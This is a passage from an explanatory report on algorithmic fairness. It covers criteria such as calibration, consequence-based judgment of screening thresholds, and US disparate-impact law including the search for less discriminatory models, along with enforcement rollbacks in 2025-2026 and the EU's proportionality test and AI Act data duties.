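| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorem doesn't explain these gaps. They arise because most coins in room A are strongly weighted, while those in room B are close to even and harder to predict.

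Hedden argues that if a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it. The coin predictor is perfectly fair because it ignores which room people are in and uses the best possible evidence. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, so none of those ten is necessary. It satisfies the eleventh, calibration within groups, because in both rooms the coin of a person with a score of *x* has a probability *x* of landing heads.

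Rooms differ from races, as Hedden admits. They have no history of oppression and don't affect which coin a person gets. But one counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough to refute a claim that a criterion is always necessary.

Hedden allows that disparities may still be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how risk is distributed in each group. Hedden thinks real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar distributions. Miss rates of 10% and 40% in two such groups would therefore be a reason to investigate, even though they are harmless in the coin example.

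Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated in both. Hedden is inclined to drop the requirement to ignore group membership in such a case.

### Coins with the wrong record

The coin example assumes that the target is right, since the predictor is trying to predict heads and everyone can see how the coins land. Suppose a clerk in room B records half of the heads as tails. The records would then show three heads among the ten people with coins labelled 0.6, and two among the ten with coins labelled 0.4. A model trained to predict the records would give the two groups scores of 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and would not predict heads for anyone in room B.

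These scores are perfectly calibrated to the records but not to the coins. A score of 0.3 in room B means a 60% chance of heads, while a score of 0.75 in room A means a 75% chance. The model therefore fails the one criterion that Hedden's argument did not rule out, but a tester who has only the clerk's records won't notice. The health-cost algorithm had the same fault, so its manufacturer can't use Hedden's argument as a defence if the score is supposed to measure need.

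The argument is less useful when two targets are both accurate but serve different aims. A model of overclaimed tax credits and a model of all underreported tax could each be calibrated for every race, yet auditors using them would audit different people. Hedden would say that both models may be fair, and that any unfairness lies in the decisions people make with them or in society at large.

Hedden compares this with a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, which deals with traffic and inequality separately. Hedden accepts that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that an algorithm's designers often can't enact them. In some of these cases, Hedden thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor. Tax agencies and software companies can't rewrite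 the tax code, so this exception could cover many of the systems people complain about.

### Judging by consequences

If neither the predictor nor a statistical pattern settles the question, designers can look at how the algorithm affects people. Coots, Linn and colleagues argue in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that an algorithm's fairness depends on its effects, not on its inputs or error rates. Their main example is lung cancer screening. A scan can find a cancer early, but it can also lead to needless worry, biopsies and surgery. Researchers have recommended scanning people whose estimated risk is above 2%, the point where the expected benefits and harms balance. The table uses estimates for people in a national screening trial.

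| Group | Share above 2% risk | Threshold for equal screening rates | Miss rate at 2% | Threshold for equal miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |

Suppose a scan does one unit of harm on average, and finding a cancer brings 50 units of benefit. At a 2% risk of cancer, the expected benefit of a scan equals its harm. Equal screening rates would harm both a Black patient with a 2.4% risk, who would miss a scan with an expected net benefit of 0.2 units (0.024 × 50 − 1), and an Asian patient with a 1.4% risk, who would get a scan with an expected net harm of 0.3 units.

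Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues make a similar case in general terms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argue that common fairness criteria have deep statistical limitations even for, say, a university that values both academic preparation and a diverse student body. Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023), likewise find that statistical fairness has no necessary connection with people's welfare. But they also identify conditions under which balanced error rates are equivalent to a welfare-based standard requiring that nobody envy another person's treatment. A statistical criterion may therefore be a good guide in some settings.

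Someone who judges an algorithm by its consequences still has to choose its target. Coots and colleagues treat a biased target as a genuine concern, and a possible example comes from the screening debate, where some models predict the years of life a scan would save instead of the risk of cancer. Suppose a scan lowers two patients' chances of dying by one percentage point each. If they survive, one would live another 30 years and the other, who is poorer, another 24. The scan saves the first an expected 0.30 years and the second 0.24, so the model ranks the richer patient higher. If injustice shortened the poorer patient's life expectancy, the ranking compounds that injustice in Hellman's sense. A consequentialist could give extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people, but would have to say how much.

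### Levelling down

The screening example resembles an older objection to equality as an ideal. If equality is good in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because the blind would no longer be worse off than others. Most people find that absurd. Applied to algorithms, the objection is that a designer told only to close a gap may do so by making the better-off group worse off rather than by helping the other group. Tests of Meta's advertising system suggest this can happen in practice.

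In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell accept much of the objection but deny that it defeats the case for equality. They blame the formulas researchers use to define fairness, which count any smaller gap between groups as an improvement, however the designer achieves it. Instead of equal rates, they propose minimum standards that a system must meet for every group, so that designers "level up" the groups it serves badly.

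In the screening example, a designer could require a miss rate of no more than about 15% in every group. White and Black patients already meet that standard at the 2% threshold, so nobody in those groups would lose a scan. Lowering the threshold to 1.3% for Asian patients and 1.1% for Hispanic patients would bring their miss rates down to about 15%.

This avoids levelling down, but it doesn't fully answer Coots and colleagues. The Asian patient with a risk of 1.4% would still get a scan that does more harm than good on average. A minimum standard works better when an extra flag does little harm, as with a free visit from a heating engineer, or when designers can meet it by improving the predictions. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether finding more cancers in a group justifies the harm to its healthy members.

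### Who may choose the objective

The firm has the most obvious claim to make such decisions because it knows its business and bears the loss if a model fails. But the people it rejects or wrongly flags also bear losses, which may not appear in its accounts. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that private companies have duties of justice even though no electorate authorised them, because they do so much to determine people's opportunities. Hedden suggests that public bodies may have stricter duties than private ones.

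A firm could also use its freedom to pursue an ambitious idea of justice. *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems* (Charley Johnson, 2023) describes a proposal by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang for "reparative" algorithms. Their example is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The tool ignored applicants' sex, but it learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and gave lower scores to applications with any sign that the applicant was a woman. Davis and colleagues would have the tool raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. The company would then have to decide which groups deserve redress and how much, and many people would dispute its right to do so.

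The people affected know better than the firm how its mistakes harm them. Their claim to a say also depends on where the fault lies. The communications scholar Mike Ananny joined a task force at the University of Southern California that found exam-monitoring software made more errors with darker-skinned students. One could blame the software, the assumption that every student has a quiet room, teachers who trusted the flags, or a university that relied on large classes and little staff time. The supplier can repair faulty software privately, but if the fault lies in the university's teaching model, students and staff have a claim to help change it. But consultation alone gives the people affected little power, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found when the city went ahead with a pilot the council had opposed.

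A legislature, unlike a firm or its customers, can bind every competitor and spread the cost of a fairer objective over everyone. Many American states, for example, have barred insurers from charging abuse victims more. But legislators can't set the threshold of every model, and a majority may care little about errors that fall on a minority. Gabbrielle Johnson suggests giving some of the work to a specialised body modelled on the regulator that approves medicines or the boards that review research on human subjects.

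The case for leaving the choice to legislators is strongest when a fairer objective would be expensive or would favour some groups over others. A firm that can switch to a better target at little cost, as the maker of the health-cost algorithm could, has no need to wait for a law.

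## When the law requires a less discriminatory design

American law sometimes requires an organisation to give up an accurate model because another would serve the same purpose with less harm to a protected group. This requirement comes from disparate-impact law, the American version of indirect-discrimination law. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for Black workers whose employer required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. The company could not show that either requirement was related to the work.

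### The three-step test

A disparate-impact case has three steps, which Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, illustrate with a loan:

1. The person suing shows that a practice produces a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women.
2. The organisation shows that the practice serves a legitimate business goal. A lender might show that its model predicts default reasonably well.
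3. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which would serve the goal equally well with a smaller disparity.

In housing cases, courts differ on whether the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). In employment cases, the plaintiff must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative.

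Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and enough money for 1,000 loans. Its model predicts who will pay an instalment late rather than who will default, because late payments show up within months and defaults can take years. Many people in group B have seasonal jobs, so they pay late in winter but repay in full. A rejected applicant from group B sues, and an expert uses the same records to train a model that predicts which loans borrowers will never repay. Chasing a late payer costs the lender $50, and an unpaid loan costs it $4,000.

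| | Lender's model (late payment) | Expert's model (unpaid loan) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 | 540 |
| Approved in group B | 400 | 460 |
| Gap in approval rates | 20 points | 8 points |
| Borrowers who pay late | 100 | 160 |
| Loans never repaid | 50 | 45 |
| Total cost to the lender | $205,000 | $188,000 |

The gap of 20 points satisfies the first step, and the lender can meet the second by showing that late payments cost money. At the third step, the expert's model cuts the gap to 8 points and saves the lender $17,000, but it does worse on the lender's target because 60 more borrowers pay late. It therefore counts as an alternative if the court takes the lender's goal to be avoiding losses, but not if the goal is prompt payment. The lender would have a better defence if each late payer cost it more than $333, because its own model would then be cheaper.

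The 45 unpaid loans are the hardest figure for the expert to prove. Repayment is a selective label, so nobody knows whether the newly approved applicants would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues point out that repayment can also take years to observe. Approval rates are easier to measure, because they depend only on the decisions.

A new objective could also count as the less discriminatory alternative. The expert could keep late payment as the target but limit the gap in approval rates during training, as Agarwal and colleagues did. If the resulting model approved 560 people in group A and 440 in group B at the same cost to the lender, it would serve the lender equally well with a smaller disparity. Giving group B a lower threshold would be legally riskier, because treating applicants differently by race is direct discrimination.

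### Many equally accurate models

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that changing a model to help a group need not lower its accuracy. For almost any prediction problem, developers could build many models that are equally accurate but treat individuals and groups differently, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Lenders often assume instead that there is one best model, so that any such change must make it less accurate.

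This is possible because accuracy depends only on how many errors a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants in each group would repay, and two models make the following decisions.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Wrongly approved | 100 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
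| Total approved | 650 | 550 | 600 | 600 |

Two lending models might each make 300 errors in 2,000 decisions, so both are 85% accurate, but the first has a gap of 10 percentage points between groups' approval rates and the second has none. The first might rely on how long applicants have lived at their address, and the second on whether they pay their rent. If both facts predict repayment equally well but people in group B move more often, the choice between them affects group B without making the lender's decisions less accurate.

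Developers are unlikely to find a less discriminatory model by accident, because every choice they make, such as which inputs to use, rules out some models before anyone has tested them. Black and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models in employment, housing and credit. An organisation that defends a model with a disparate impact would have to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model. New regulations would also require organisations to search for less discriminatory models and adopt them.

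The duty to search for a less discriminatory model would fall on the organisation because it already builds and compares models, while a rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or computing power to do so. No court had ruled on such a duty when Black and colleagues proposed it. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), regulators have sometimes encouraged firms to search voluntarily.

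Multiplicity concerns models that solve the same prediction problem. The hypothetical lender could, in good faith, compare thousands of models that predict late payment without trying to predict unpaid loans. A search that starts from the firm's existing target may therefore miss the largest available improvement.

### What a search can find

Solon Barocas co-wrote both the proposal for a duty to search and the paper by Laufer and colleagues on the limits of searching. Laufer and colleagues also take the target as given, though they note that a plaintiff could challenge it or propose an alternative that involves no prediction.

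One limit comes from how developers test models. They normally check a model's predictions on held-out data, which are records kept out of training, because a model can score perfectly on records it has already seen by memorising them. By the time a case reaches court, the plaintiff's expert may have seen every available record, leaving none to serve as held-out data.

Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves everyone in a lender's old data who repaid, and every applicant since the lender began using its model. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. They conclude that courts can't identify a less discriminatory alternative from measurements alone. A court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to be as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. A simple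 model is often safer than a complex one that fits the old records better.

The choice of data also matters. Suppose tests showed no difference between two models, and the lender picked the one that later proved more unequal. Laufer and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the lender based on information it could not have had. But a court deciding which model the lender should use from now on would have good reason to look at the new data.

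#### Whether an alternative can exist

A lender might argue that a gap is unavoidable because the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

*U* = TPR − *λ* × FPR

where TPR is the share of reliable applicants the lender approves, FPR is the share of unreliable applicants it approves, and *λ* is how much weight it gives to the second. A rule with equal approval rates can match the lender's model only if the lender's *U* is no higher than

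*U*\* = 1 − min[*n*₁/*n*₊, *λn*₂/*n*₋] × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of reliable and unreliable applicants, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with group 1 having the higher rate.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B would repay, and *λ* is 1. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. The lender could close the gap by rejecting 200 people in group A who would repay, which lowers TPR by 200/1,200, or 0.167. Or it could approve 200 people in group B who wouldn't repay, which raises FPR by 200/800, or 0.25. The first option lowers *U* less, so *U*\* is 0.833. A model that approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't has a *U* of 0.8. Some rule with no gap would be at least as useful, so the lender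 can't attribute its model's gap to the difference in repayment rates.

This result refutes the claim that no alternative could exist, but it doesn't identify one. The ceiling assumes perfect prediction of who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues warn that a realistic model may fall well short of it. The cheapest way to close the gap in the example is also levelling down, since it turns away 200 reliable people in group A.

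*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. This would exclude the rule in the example, which is less accurate for group A than the lender's model. The paper also proposes a statistical test that starts from the presumption that no such alternative exists and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. If the test doesn't reject the presumption, an alternative may still exist.

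#### How hard the best model is to find

Finding the least discriminatory model can also take too much computing. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into types and decides which types to approve. Reaching an exact combination of usefulness and equality is like choosing numbers from a long list so that they add up to a given total. Laufer and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is NP-hard even for a lender with complete information, and no known method solves every large NP-hard problem quickly.

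But they also showed that a lender with complete information can quickly get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law requires an alternative to be better by a meaningful margin, a lender that has come close enough is safe, and the difficulty of finding the very best model doesn't excuse a lender from looking for a better one.

#### A search with a hundred models

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search by training 100 versions of the same kind of model, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random starting points. They picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of held-out records, then tested it on another set. The table compares that version with the average of all 100, for models that predict whether an American earns more than $50,000. A random forest combines many decision trees.

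| Model and method | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | Chance that the chosen model had the smallest gap in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
| Random forest, new starting point | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 37% |

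All four searches narrowed the gap, and the random forests also became slightly more useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, none of the searches made a significant difference.

The last column gives a reason not to punish firms too readily. With random forests, the search usually rejected a model that turned out to be less discriminatory in the final test. If courts treated every such rejection as evidence of wrongdoing, firms would have an incentive not to search.

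The reductions are also modest. Retraining at random produces only models very similar to the original, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that changing the loss function could achieve larger reductions. Changing the target can have an even larger effect. In Obermeyer and colleagues' health-care study, it nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients. The two studies use different measures, but their results suggest that a duty to search would achieve more if it also covered the target.

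### American law in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The president can tell agencies what to enforce but can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the order's effect differs between fields.

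The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination by lenders. Those rules included an "effects test", based on congressional reports from the 1970s, until the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed it. The agency argued that the Act does not mention disparate impact and lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other laws. The rule took effect on 21 July, but Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

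The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The National Urban League and an association of community developers challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawsuit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rejected borrowers can still argue in court that the Act covers disparate impact, but the Act protects lenders who follow the agency's rules in good faith.

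Housing law is more secure because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete its own version of the disparate-impact test and leave the test to the courts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD did not call such claims invalid. The proposal had not been finalized as of August. Tenants can therefore still bring cases like the one against SafeRent, but lawsuits by the federal government, like the one that led to Meta's settlement, are now unlikely. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, so the CFPB's rule does not free mortgage lenders from disparate-impact claims.

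The order most fully affects programmes that receive federal money, such as hospitals and schools. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in these programmes, and many agencies had written rules that extended the ban to disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, which left the agencies to enforce the rules on disparate impact. In August, HUD proposed repealing its own Title VI rules and gave this difference as a reason (HUD, 2026).

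Several agencies have already rescinded their disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 and the Transportation Department in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* describes the health department's similar repeal, which took effect immediately on 24 July. A patient harmed by a hospital's cost-predicting algorithm would now find it very hard to bring a disparate-impact complaint under Title VI.

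Congress wrote the three-step test for disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so no agency can remove it, and workers can still sue. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which had acted against Rite Aid over its use of face recognition, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

States are trying to make up for weaker federal enforcement. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing (Place 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). The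 risk of a lawsuit for a firm that builds algorithms therefore depends increasingly on where its customers live and whether they can afford to sue.

### The objection that redesign is itself discrimination

HUD's main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to consider race and to balance their results by race, which the Constitution generally forbids. This applies directly to redesign, because an organisation has to measure racial disparities to search for a less discriminatory model. The duty that Black and colleagues propose would therefore require it to take race into account.

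The argument is strongest against a system that treats applicants differently by race, such as one with separate thresholds. It is weaker against a change in what the system predicts, because a lender that predicts unpaid loans instead of late payments applies one rule to everybody and has a business reason for it.

The legal risk of changing a model may also depend on when a firm changes it. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates would have been promoted. But the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. By analogy, a firm takes less risk if it compares models before using one than if it withdraws decisions people already rely on. The analogy is imperfect because comparing the racial effects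 of finished models comes closer to looking at results than designing an exam does.

### Proportionality in European law

European Union law tests indirect discrimination much as British law does. Under the equality directives, a challenged rule must have a legitimate aim, and the means of achieving it must be "appropriate and necessary". Courts can therefore examine both what a system is for and how it works. Once claimants establish a presumption of discrimination, the organisation must justify its system.

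The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2015 to CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria. To stop tampering, CHEZ had hung its meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, so high that residents could not read them. Its meters elsewhere were less than two metres up. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. It told the Bulgarian court to decide whether less harmful measures would have worked and, even if none would, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

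The last question goes beyond the American test. Suppose the model of unpaid loans cost the invented lender $10,000 more than its current model, instead of saving $17,000. An American plaintiff would struggle to show that this model served the lender equally well. A European court could still decide that saving $10,000 did not justify a 20-point gap in approval rates. The directives don't specify how much an organisation must spend to avoid a disparity, so the outcome is harder to predict.

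Claimants in the Dutch and French cases on Meta's job ads challenged an algorithm's objective as indirect discrimination. Outside employment, such claims have a narrower basis in EU law. The EU's equality directives cover race and sex discrimination in access to goods and services, but their protection against age, disability and religious discrimination applies mainly to employment, so an older borrower challenging a lending algorithm for age discrimination has to rely on national law.

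### The AI Act's duty on data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before anyone complains. It classes many uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under safeguards.

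The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments would also let more developers use sensitive data to correct bias. The original date stands unless an amendment is in force, so developers should check the Act's current text before relying on the later dates.

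Critics of a duty centred on data can point to cases where the data were not the problem. Amnesty International's argument about "flawless" data and a discriminatory goal applies to the invented lender. The lender's records of late payments could be complete, accurate and representative, and its model would still reject people in group B who would have repaid. A data bias profile would help a developer comply with Article 10, but would not show that late payment was the wrong thing to predict.

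Article 10 is somewhat broader than this criticism suggests, because it also covers design choices and developers' assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A developer who uses medical costs to represent need would have to state that assumption, and an inspector could then question it.

Other parts of the Act deal with objectives more directly. Article 9 requires developers to identify risks to fundamental rights and, where technically feasible, remove or reduce them through the system's design. Their technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for. Article 27 requires public bodies and credit-scoring organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring.

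These duties only partly address the criticism. A developer must record its objective and consider the risks, but the duties don't establish when one target is better than another or give a rejected borrower the right to a different model. To get one, the borrower still has to bring a case under discrimination law. The developer's documentation could be valuable evidence, but the Act requires developers to show it to the authorities, not to rejected applicants.
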